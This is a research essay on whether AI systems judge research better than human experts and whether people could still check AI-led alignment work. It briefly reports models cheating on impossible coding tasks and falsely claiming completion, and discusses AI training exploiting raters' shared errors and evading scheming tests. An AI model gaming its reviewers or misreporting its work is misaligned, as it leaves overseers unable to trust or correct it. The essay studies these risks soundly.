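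Within the human ideas and within the AI ideas, scores before the experiments were poor predictors of scores afterwards. The correlation between overall scores before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, so the ideas that excited reviewers most tended to score lower afterwards, but with 24 ideas this could easily be chance. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate ability to predict. The scores after the experiments are also opinions, and the reviewers who gave them disagree too, which would make any real relationship look weaker.

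### Forecasts and grants

Predicting a measured result avoids that last problem, because the answer does not depend on a second set of reviewers. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which forecasters say which of two research ideas, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, will do better on a set of benchmarks. The answers come from experiments in published papers. In NLP, an AI system trained for the task was right 64.4% of the time and beat human experts (25 took part in the study) by a large margin, so the experts can't have been far above the 50% that guessing would give. The test covers only ideas that made it into a paper, so it doesn't show whether experts can spot hopeless ones.

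Grant panels face a similar task because they choose which projects to fund before the work is done. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Fogelholm and others, which found that panel discussion did not make reviews of medical research proposals more reliable. This is evidence about whether panels agree, not about whether they fund the projects that turn out best.

### What supervisors can rely on today

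People still choose the direction of AI research. In early 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed risks at four leading AI companies and found no evidence that any of them relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions (cited in Kanke, 2026, *rTaste*). If the studies above are a fair guide, the people making these choices can screen out some weak proposals but are not good at ranking the strong ones.

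The studies may underestimate the best researchers. Most of the reviewers in the first study by Si and colleagues were PhD students and postdocs, and they spent about half an hour on each idea. Senior researchers at an AI company know their own projects far better and see which of their past choices worked. *AI 2027* surveyed its authors' friends, who thought that taste varies a lot between colleagues. But that was an opinion too, and nobody has shown that a laboratory's leaders would do much better on the same test. Kanke proposes testing this, at least for small experiments, by giving human researchers and AI agents the same research budget and comparing how they spend it.

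A committee may also miss an incorrect proof because it didn't have enough time to check it. With more hours or more reviewers, committees would catch more of these errors. The extra time and reviewers would help less with disagreements about which of two sound papers is more important, since seeing the other side's reviews rarely changed anyone's mind.

So far, AI researchers have made up for their weak judgement of untested ideas by running experiments. Experts judge results better than proposals, though still imperfectly, and a failed experiment corrects a bad guess. People have little skill at predicting which research will succeed, so the claim that they will lose control of research because AI systems have better taste cannot rest on the loss of that skill. It would be more serious if people lost the ability to tell what results show.

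Trying ideas out works less well when the result that matters comes late or can't be measured, as in much of alignment research. Suppose a laboratory has ten strong proposals for aligning its next system and has to choose before any experiment can separate them. Its experts would have to compare strong proposals without results, which is the kind of judgment they are worst at, even if people had written all ten.

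## Do AI systems already judge research better than human experts?

Experts are poor at ranking strong ideas before anyone has tried them, so an AI system could beat them without being very good itself. Researchers published several tests of AI research taste in 2026, and the results seem to conflict. In one test, the best AI model agreed with safety researchers only slightly more often than a coin toss would. In another, the best model needed less than half as much computing time as the best human experts to solve research problems equally well. The tests use different standards for a right answer, and under some of them an AI system could never outperform people.

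### What counts as a right answer

Baig and colleagues use the preferences of experienced safety researchers as their standard. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks how closely AI proposals resemble the papers that researchers later published. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses citations, which show how the field received a paper. Jaffe and Sherburn and Kanke have the experiments run and look at the results.

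| Test | What the AI system does | What decides the score | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Picks the better of two safety research proposals | Preferences of experienced researchers | Other researchers |
| Zhong and colleagues | Writes proposals from the literature up to 2025 | Similarity to papers from 2026 | The 2026 papers' similarity to one another |
| Tong and colleagues | Picks the paper with more citations | Citation counts | Other AI models |
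| Jaffe and Sherburn | Designs experiments on a set problem and interprets them | Quality of the resulting solution | 24 human experts |
| Kanke | Proposes experiments, predicts their results and ranks them | Results of the experiments and ratings by AI auditors | Chance, and fresh copies of the same models |

An AI system can't beat people on a test whose answers are people's preferences. Suppose experts compare 100 pairs of proposals, and in 70 of them they prefer the one that would really work better. A system with perfect taste would agree with the experts on those 70 pairs, but the test would mark it wrong on the other 30, where the experts were mistaken. A system that copied the experts, errors included, would score 100%. A high score shows that a system has learned what experts like, which is useful if it has to stand in for their feedback, but a low score could mean that its taste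 is either worse or better than theirs.

An AI system could predict citations better than people do, since citations don't depend on one group of judges. It would then be better at forecasting what the field will find useful or interesting, which is partly a matter of fashion. To show that a system chooses research better than people, someone has to carry out both the projects it chose and the projects people chose, and measure which worked better.

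### Agreement with researchers

Baig and colleagues had to work hard to find proposals that experts agreed about. They had Claude Opus 4.6 guess which questions might have led to 93 proposals that people had presented in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The model then wrote 135 new proposals from 45 questions, some of which the team had written. The team recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field, and four of them scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

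Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, about as often as chance. Some researchers had misread a proposal, while others disagreed about whether a technique would work. Agreement rose to 68% among researchers who had discussed the proposals and felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that other researchers would make the same choice 77% of the time.

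Claude Fable 5, the best of the AI models, matched the researchers' choice in 60% of the pairs. None of the others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did clearly better than guessing, though those two were among the strongest models on general tests at the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points in either direction.

People did better than AI models here, but only on pairs that Baig and colleagues had selected because people agreed about them. On the full set, researchers agreed too rarely for their preferences to serve as a standard.

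Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs written for the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the pairs that came from different questions, so better instructions or training might close part of the gap. Examples of the researchers' earlier choices helped some models and not others. The models often used them to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, and chose accordingly.

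AI models also approve too many ideas. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench* from 1,099 research proposals, which they reconstructed from papers submitted to the ICLR conference and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. According to Kanke, they found that language models are strongly biased towards approval. If human reviewers are better at spotting poor papers than at picking the best ones, as Cortes and Lawrence concluded, then AI judges are weak at the part of reviewing that people do best. The labels are reviewers' opinions, so some of the proposals counted as wrongly approved may have been sound.

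### Resemblance to human research

Zhong and colleagues gave AI agents the literature from four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these with the papers researchers published between January and August 2026. Language models summarised each proposal and paper under five headings (type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan) and judged which of them matched. Rarer kinds of match counted for more.

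Researchers seldom match each other on this measure either. In one of the four areas, machine learning systems, the 2026 papers scored 13.6% when compared with one another. On average, the AI proposals reached 18% of the human level for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited. Having AI write up to 17 times as many proposals did little to close the gap.

The AI agents came closer to people's research problems and motivations than to their solutions. One of the 2026 papers concerns language models made of many parts, called experts, that load only the parts they need. Because loading takes time, the human researchers retrained the component that picks the experts to reuse recently loaded ones. One AI proposal addressed the same problem but left the model unchanged and added a system to predict which experts it would need next and load them early.

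Zhong and colleagues tested whether AI proposals that nobody had published were good ideas that people had missed. They asked 11 experienced reviewers to score 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals averaged 38.5 overall and the human papers 49.5. The gap was 4 points for presentation and 20 for expected success. The gap in expected success was 26 points for AI proposals that resembled no human paper and 15 points for those that resembled one. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unusual proposals were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

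The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the human papers as AI-generated, so a dislike of AI writing could have lowered the AI proposals' scores. The human documents came from projects that researchers had completed and published, whereas nobody had tried the AI proposals. Reviewers were again predicting which ideas would succeed, which people do badly.

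Resembling human research is also a doubtful sign of quality. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched human ideas most often but received by far the lowest ratings from reviewers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on feasibility and expected success. None of the six was a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

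### Predicting citations

Tong and colleagues built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had clearly more citations. They trained language models to pick the more cited paper from the titles, abstracts and publication dates. A model had to choose correctly with the papers in both orders, because some small models kept choosing the same position. One of these models scored 4% on computer science papers before training.

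The best trained model was right for 82.7% of the pairs of papers, up from 69.7% before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without any special training. The trained model did about as well (83.1%) on papers from 2025, which were newer than its training data, and it picked the paper with the better review scores in 88.5% of a set of ICLR pairs. Training still helped when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same researcher, so the models had learned more than which authors are famous.

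The 83% result doesn't show that AI judges papers better than experts, because no experts judged the same pairs. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers' scores barely predicted the later citations of accepted papers, but that was a harder test. Accepted papers at one conference are all fairly good, while these pairs contain papers with very different citation counts. Abstracts also usually state what a project found, whereas choosing research requires judging it before the results exist.

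Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. Its ideas won 81.5% of comparisons with those of its untrained version. But three other language models judged the comparisons, and nobody carried out the ideas. Si and colleagues had earlier found that AI ideas no longer beat human ideas once researchers carried them out.

In December 2025, Parv Mahajan and colleagues posted *TastyBench*, an early research update that defined good taste as the ability to predict how quickly a paper collects citations. They found that leading models were quite bad at this, but suspected that citations were a flawed measure of taste. They also distinguished strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. AI systems have made the clearest progress on tactical taste.

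### Designing experiments for a set problem

Jaffe and Sherburn have the best evidence so far that an AI system has surpassed human experts. The eight tasks in TasteVal, their test of experimental taste, include choosing training data, training language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. They keep the tasks secret so that AI companies can't train on them, but they describe one unused task.

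In that example, the researcher gets about five billion word fragments of raw web text in nine languages, with roughly 120 times as much Chinese as Zulu. They must select 500 million of these to train a small language model that does well in all nine. One sensible first experiment gives every language an equal share and filters nothing. Later experiments can show how much a cleverer selection helps.

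The person or AI model being tested, called the Researcher, describes experiments for the Coder to run. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the description. It returns numbers without explanations or suggestions, so that its own research taste doesn't help the Researcher. Another AI model rejects any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions.

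After each experiment, the Researcher sees the solution's score on one set of data. The final result is the score on a second, hidden set. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip, or after 120 hours in total.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand, and the experts designed and interpreted their experiments without AI help. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human standard. AI models made six attempts per task, and their results were averaged. Comparing the models' average with the best human attempt makes the test harder for the models.

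The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ computing hours the model needs to reach the same score

Suppose the expert's solution scores 1 at the end of the 40 hours, while the model's solution reaches 1 after 20 hours and ends at 1.5. The compute multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2, so the model has twice the expert's experimental taste. The comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. If the model instead ended at a score the expert had reached after 10 hours, its multiplier would be 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25.

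The table also shows how good the final solutions were, regardless of how long they took, on a scale where 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the best expert's.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final quality (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
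| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best human attempt | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |

Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. The intervals for Fable 5.1, Astra and Opus 5 include 1, so these models may only have matched the experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and results vary a lot between them. Opus 5.5 refused to do one task, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changes its multiplier.

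Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level in less than half the computing time, but its final solutions were only 14% better. An attempt cost an average of $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, and salaries accounted for most of the difference.

The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The quality of the final solutions has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. So the recent jump is in how quickly AI models match the experts' solutions, and much less in how far they surpass them.

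### How the AI models did it

The models succeeded without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn used another AI model to sort 540 of their submitted solutions into four classes:

- Tuned solutions follow an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- Composed solutions combine several published components in a new way.
- Modified solutions change the structure of at least one component.
- Invented solutions contain a component that does not exist in the literature.

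None of the 540 was an invention, nor was any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. The experts didn't invent anything either (20% of their submissions were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified), so this doesn't show that people had better ideas. Forty hours on one chip may not leave much room for invention, or the tasks may not need it.

The experts were better at judging whether a result meant anything. Training the same model twice from different random starting points gives slightly different scores. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for it. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed this while reading some of the records but didn't measure it. It matters for supervision because a researcher who mistakes noise for progress will report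 false discoveries. Fable 5.1 also tended to pack several training runs into one experiment and rarely gave up on an idea halfway, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

Most research doesn't come with a reliable score. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the data that models had used to check their progress. Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models tried to build their own tests. Opus 5 often looked for public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

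With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts also had the scoring method, so the 0.54 figure compares a model without it to people with it. Without it, the experts would probably have been slower too. Nobody yet knows which would do better if neither had a score to follow.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. A good forecaster can skip experiments whose outcome is obvious. The best models have closed about half the gap between repeating the previous score and the best prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by about October 2030. People didn't make the same predictions, so this doesn't show whether models or people are better at judging experiments in advance.

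The tasks also suit AI systems because scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, one chip is enough, and nobody has to coordinate with a team. Jaffe and Sherburn say these features may make AI models look better than they would in a leading laboratory. On the other hand, AI companies may not yet be training directly for this skill, and Jaffe and Sherburn put little effort into getting the best out of the models. When they made Opus 5 think at length between experiments, it wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, and its multiplier rose, although the rise could be chance.

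### Choosing which experiment to run

Kanke gave AI systems more freedom. Six models each received seven recent natural language processing papers with their code, but no suggestion of what to do next. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments, once alone and once as a team of copies. It stated in advance what result would count as success, estimated the chance of that result, and ranked the five by how much they were worth pursuing. A separate AI system then tried to run every experiment.

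Three AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. An experiment counted as new if two other AI judges had found no close match in the literature. About three in five of the experiments from the four larger models met all three criteria, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models.

Most of the experiments were also obvious next steps. About two-thirds built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. One paper proposed a faster way for a model to write text, and the four larger models all began with the same check of its argument, whether they worked alone or in teams. Of the 194 good experiments, 73 went beyond the paper in a way that AI reviewers did not consider obvious.

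The models' rankings were little better than the order in which they wrote the experiments down. A model's top-ranked experiment was also the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the first experiment it wrote down was the favourite about as often. The difference was 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. Models tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank them in roughly the same order.

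The models' predictions were more accurate than a baseline that always predicted the average success rate. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and what happened (1 if the result occurred, 0 if not), averaged over all forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 for a result that occurs scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The models averaged 0.192, compared with 0.240 for that baseline. A fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the plans did about equally well, so designing the experiments gave a model no measurable insight into how they would turn out.

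The experiments were real, but the judgments of their value were opinions from AI models. Two of the three auditors were also among the models being tested. Like the tested models, the auditors ranked obvious experiments higher, so they may have shared the same preferences. No human researchers did the same task, so the study can't show whether people would rank the experiments better, and evidence from peer review suggests they might not. The study does show that producing many good experiments and knowing which one to run first are separate skills.

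### What the trend would mean for forecasts

Forecasters care about how fast taste improves as well as how good it is now. In the AI Futures Model, the successor to the AI 2027 team's earlier forecasts, better taste makes each experiment more productive. This leads to better algorithms, which produce more capable AI systems with better taste. If each round is quicker than the last, progress speeds up without any other improvement. This scenario is called a taste-only singularity. Whether it happens depends heavily on how much taste improves with each step in capability.

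Until now, forecasters have had to rely on expert judgement to estimate how quickly research taste improves as AI capability rises. Jaffe and Sherburn measured it instead, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to track capability. Under the settings that Kokotajlo chose in August 2026, taste doubles with every 8 points on the index. According to the trend since December 2025, it doubles with every 4.6 points. If capability rose by 16 points, taste would improve fourfold under Kokotajlo's settings and elevenfold under the recent trend.

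With the new number, the share of simulations that produce a taste-only singularity rises from 51% to 88%. The median date for artificial superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability that it arrives before 2030 rises from 46% to 69%.

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that results from one chip with quick scoring apply to a leading laboratory, and that a trend covering less than a year will continue. It also assumes that abilities they didn't test, such as choosing problems, improve equally fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped design the test, so it isn't a fully independent check on their model.

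The result of the second forecast that Jaffe and Sherburn adjusted depends heavily on removing people from the process. Cunningham and colleagues modelled when AI could keep improving its own algorithms without outside help, and estimated that it could not yet do so. Adding the new taste trend makes self-sustaining progress possible across most of their plausible range, but only if AI directs every experiment and the laboratory spends nothing on human researchers. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, the result holds only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

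### Who chooses the research now

AI companies do not say that they have handed over this choice. The METR assessment that Kanke cites found no sign that four leading companies had done so, but it dates from February and March 2026, before the release of any of the models that scored above the best human attempts.

Later self-reports from AI companies describe more automation, but still under human direction. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under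 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate.

AI systems have matched human experts, and one has probably passed them, at choosing the next experiment when someone else has set the problem and a reliable score arrives within minutes. Nobody has shown that AI systems choose problems better than people, and they seem worse at telling a real improvement from noise. Capabilities research has many tasks with quick, reliable scores, so AI taste is likely to overtake human taste there first. Much of alignment research has no such score, and so far no test could show that an AI system has better taste than the researchers who would have to judge its work.

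## Why would worse taste stop people from checking the work?

Suppose an AI system does come to choose research better than any person. People might still be able to check its work, just as Wen and colleagues recognised good results from directions they had expected to fail. *AI 2027* never argues for the step from worse taste to an inability to check, so anyone who defends the claim has to supply an argument. It needs four premises:

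1. AI proposals draw on knowledge that people lack.
2. Human ratings of those proposals therefore track their true value poorly.
3. Extra time or extra readers do not fix this.
4. Training rewards whatever looks good to the rater, so AI systems learn to exploit the rater's errors.

If all four hold, supervisors approve bad research, and more time or staff would not reveal the mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to making this argument in print. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and write about AI systems that do alignment research without trying to deceive anyone. Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and "for which human judgement is systematically flawed", rather than from a gap in taste between AI systems and people.

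### Knowledge that people lack

An AI system can have better research taste than people without knowing anything they don't. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the strongest AI models matched or beat the experts by choosing, combining and adapting published components, and an expert could have looked up the source of each one.

When a system knows more than its supervisor, whether she can check its judgment depends partly on whether it can explain what it knows. It may reject an idea because an experiment failed three weeks earlier. A supervisor who hasn't heard about that experiment will misjudge the idea, but she can learn what the system knows by reading the report. Or the system may reject the idea because thousands of past experiments have given it a sense of what fails, which it can't put into words. More reading would not give the supervisor that sense. Bowkis and colleagues think that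 future alignment research may depend on patterns of this kind, or on concepts unlike any that people use. Human experts also have hunches they can't explain, so supervisors already face a mild version of premise 1.

Some researchers are deliberately looking for unfamiliar ideas. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) is about sampling research directions that are coherent but "cognitively unavailable", meaning people are unlikely to think of them. To check the paper's AI judge, five experts compared ten pairs of reports by automated research systems. Pairs of experts agreed on only 58% of the comparisons, which is close to the rate expected from guessing. But experts agree about as rarely on research proposals written by people, so the figure doesn't show that unfamiliar ideas caused the disagreement.

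The psychologist David Dunning describes a "predicament of the flawed evaluator", in which people have to assess others using expertise that has gaps in it, and often fail to recognise great competence. The chapter *Dunning Kruger Effect* describes a double burden, in which the gaps that lead people into mistakes also stop them from noticing when others choose more wisely. Much of the evidence for this comes from people who perform poorly in a field, whereas supervisors at an AI company are among the best in theirs. It is unknown how large a gap would stop them from recognising better choices.

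### What weak ratings cost

A small model makes premise 2 precise. Suppose every proposal has a true value, which nobody knows until someone does the work, and a score from a human rater. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is r. The rater scores k proposals and picks the one with the highest score.

A proposal with score s has an expected true value of r × s. The favourite has the highest of k scores, so:

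expected true value of the favourite = r × (expected maximum of k draws)

The expected maximum is 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. The table gives the resulting gain, in standard deviations, over a random pick.

| Correlation between score and true value | Favourite of 10 | Favourite of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (perfect rater) | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 2.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0 (rater guesses) | 0 | 0 |

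A gain of 1.23 means that the chosen proposal is better than about 89% of proposals, and a gain of 0.46 means that it is better than about 68%. More proposals are a poor substitute for a better rater. A rater with r = 0.3 would need to choose from roughly 30,000 proposals to match what a rater with r = 0.8 gets from ten.

An r of 0.3 is not a harsh assumption for judgement before results. Si and colleagues found a correlation only about half as high between the overall scores human ideas received before and after the experiments, although noise in the later scores may hide part of the relationship. Those ideas contained no knowledge beyond human reach, yet the experts were still poor at judging them. So premise 2 has decent support for untried ideas even if premise 1 is false.

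Poor ratings do less harm than the table suggests if the proposals are good to begin with. If an AI system's average proposal is one standard deviation better than the average human one, a supervisor with r = 0.3 who picks from ten AI proposals gets one that is, on average, 1.46 standard deviations above the human average. A supervisor with r = 0.8 who picks from ten human proposals gets one that is 1.23 above it. The first supervisor gets better research while understanding less of it, but she depends on the system to keep offering good proposals and would be slow to notice if it stopped.

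### What more readers can fix

Premise 3 fails if reviewers make independent mistakes. Averaging their scores cancels the errors and keeps the part that tracks true value. With n reviewers, the correlation becomes:

r(n) = r ÷ √(r² + (1 − r²) ÷ n)

For r = 0.3 and 25 reviewers, this gives 0.3 ÷ √(0.09 + 0.91 ÷ 25), or about 0.84. A group of individually weak reviewers would then choose better than the single rater with r = 0.8, and the company could make up for their weak individual judgment by paying for 25 reviews of each proposal.

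The result changes if reviewers share some of their errors. Let c be the share of the error variance that all reviewers have in common. Averaging only removes the rest:

r(n) = r ÷ √(r² + (1 − r²) × (c + (1 − c) ÷ n))

| Share of error in common | Correlation, 25 reviewers | Correlation, unlimited reviewers | Gain from favourite of 10, 25 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
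| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| All | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Even if reviewers share only a tenth of their error, no number of them gets past 0.71. If they share half, 25 reviewers do little better than one.

Extra time works similarly. A reviewer who rereads a proposal corrects slips of attention but still has the same misconceptions.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

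Peer review offers some hope that reviewers' errors are independent. After adjusting for leniency, Cortes and Lawrence attributed about half of the variance in scores to each reviewer's personal opinion, which averages out across reviewers. But the half on which reviewers agree could reflect the paper's quality or a prejudice they all hold. We can only tell which by comparing their verdicts with what turned out to be true.

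*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* tested five experts on 45 pairs of methods in natural language processing. They guessed which method in each pair had done better in published experiments, and the majority was right on 48.9% of the pairs. If each expert were right 60% of the time and they erred independently, the majority would be right about 68% of the time. The best performer on each topic, picked after the guesses were scored, averaged 60.0%.

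The experts also voted with their own majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would do so about 69% of the time, and a difference that large over 45 pairs is unlikely to be chance. So the experts tended to lean the same way, but that didn't make them right. One cause was mathematical complexity, which often misled them when the more mathematical method was the worse one.

This is the most direct evidence for shared error, but it is limited. With 45 pairs, the majority's true accuracy could be from about 34% to 64%. The experts spent nine minutes on each judgement, and the researchers called this set of pairs challenging. The majority might have been more accurate with more time or an easier sample.

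Length may be another shared bias. *Ideation Arena* (2026) had experts compare AI-written proposals. When two systems had similar ratings, the experts preferred the longer proposal in 52.8% to 58.7% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. The effect is small, and some of it may be justified, since a longer proposal can describe its method in more detail.

Whole disciplines have shared an error for decades. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Asking more physicists in 1880 would not have exposed the error, because physicists generally believed in the aether. They gave the idea up because of an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

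Research done by AI systems could lead reviewers to make new mistakes in common. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes a test for hidden goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so human reviewers may all miss it because they don't think to look for it, although any of them could fix it once somebody pointed it out. Reviewers who rely on the same AI system to explain a proposal would also pick up any slant in its explanation.

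Pieces of evidence can share errors, just as reviewers can. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new system isn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a hidden objective. Suppose the team starts at even odds that the system is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. If the team treats the papers as independent, it gets odds of 2¹⁰ to 1 against scheming, or about a 0.1% chance of it. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about why AI systems behave as they do, they may count for little more than one paper, which leaves about a one in three chance. A reader who checked the papers one at a time could find nothing wrong with any of them and still miss the shared assumption.

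### When errors become a target

The selection model treats rating errors as random. With r = 0.3, the top-rated of 100 proposals has an average score 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, but its true quality is only 0.75 standard deviations above, because the highest scorer is usually one that looks better than it is. A rater who knows how unreliable her scores are can correct for this, and choosing from more proposals still helps, though slowly.

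Training on ratings changes the proposals. Suppose reviewers are impressed by formal derivations. An AI system can add one to any proposal in seconds, while finding a better idea may take many experiments, so the easiest way to raise its score is to add derivations without improving the research. If complicated methods start to displace simpler ones that work better, the correlation between ratings and quality can turn negative. At r = −0.3, the reviewers' favourite of ten proposals is 0.46 standard deviations worse than an average proposal, so the company would do better to choose at random.

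Training also favours the errors that reviewers have in common, because appealing to a shared prejudice raises the rating whoever the reviewer is, whereas appealing to one person's quirk helps only when that person does the rating. Twenty-five reviewers whose errors were mostly independent at the start could therefore face research full of the few errors they share, even if the system doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Bowkis and colleagues make the related point that the mistakes left in AI-written research will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

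AI systems sometimes claim success they haven't had. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. The developers knew the tasks were impossible, so they could easily expose any claim of success. The tests therefore don't show whether people can spot a false claim when they don't already know the answer.

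Premise 4 also depends on what developers reward. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing until the researchers trained it on 6,000 pairs of methods with known results. It then chose correctly on 77.0% of the full test set. The reward was based on measured performance, so impressing a reader would not have increased it. Companies can train on outcomes like these in much of capabilities research, but in alignment research they more often have to use ratings, which makes the premise plausible there.

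### Judging work that one could not do

The first objection to the argument is that people often judge skills they lack. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call one form of this technical connoisseurship. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on their work, gives the example of an architect who has never laid a tile but can recommend tiles. The ability comes from practice at judging. According to Physics World's *spot the physicist*, Collins and his colleagues also point out that physicists aren't doing experiments when they referee papers or judge grant proposals. If judging is a skill of its own, a supervisor could have worse research taste than an AI and still be a good judge of its work.

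That is right, and it defeats any version of the argument in which people must be able to do research in order to evaluate it. But the architect knows something about tiling, from seeing how tiles wear in other buildings and talking to the people who lay them. Collins and Evans argue that people can use their understanding of a subject to judge only those who know less about it than they do. They can judge an expert who knows more by reputation or manner, but then they are trusting the expert without checking the work. A reviewer of their book for American Scientist found the idea promising but complained that it doesn't tell a juror or a patient how much understanding is enough.

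Supervisors of AI research at leading laboratories can now talk to the people who invented the methods. If AI systems invented most of the methods and discussed them mainly with each other, supervisors would have fewer ways to learn what good work looks like.

### Reading the result

Another objection is that a person who chooses projects badly can still judge a finished result. In the second study by Si and colleagues, reviewers spent an average of 52.5 minutes on each finished project and found weaknesses that earlier reviewers had missed in the proposals. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't need better taste than Claude Opus 5.5 or their experts to tell that the model had beaten the experts, because they compared scores on hidden data. An AI auditor also searched the records for cheating, such as training on data reserved for checking progress, and Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed by hand every case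 it flagged.

This objection succeeds where research has ground truth. The supervisor doesn't need to know why the system chose an experiment if she can see that the resulting model is better. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made their tasks easy to verify. Even a clear result can also be hard to interpret. When Wen and colleagues' method gained only half a point on the larger model, it was unclear whether the method or the trial was at fault.

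Results are harder to interpret in alignment research. Developers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see what it does, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models trained to misbehave. A supervisor can see that a system passed 98% of the honesty tests, but she has to judge whether that is evidence of how it will behave once it has real power. This judgement is like the ones in premise 2, and she has to make it before she can see that behaviour. So the objection limits the argument to research without ground truth, but doesn't refute it there.

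### Experiments that everyone can see

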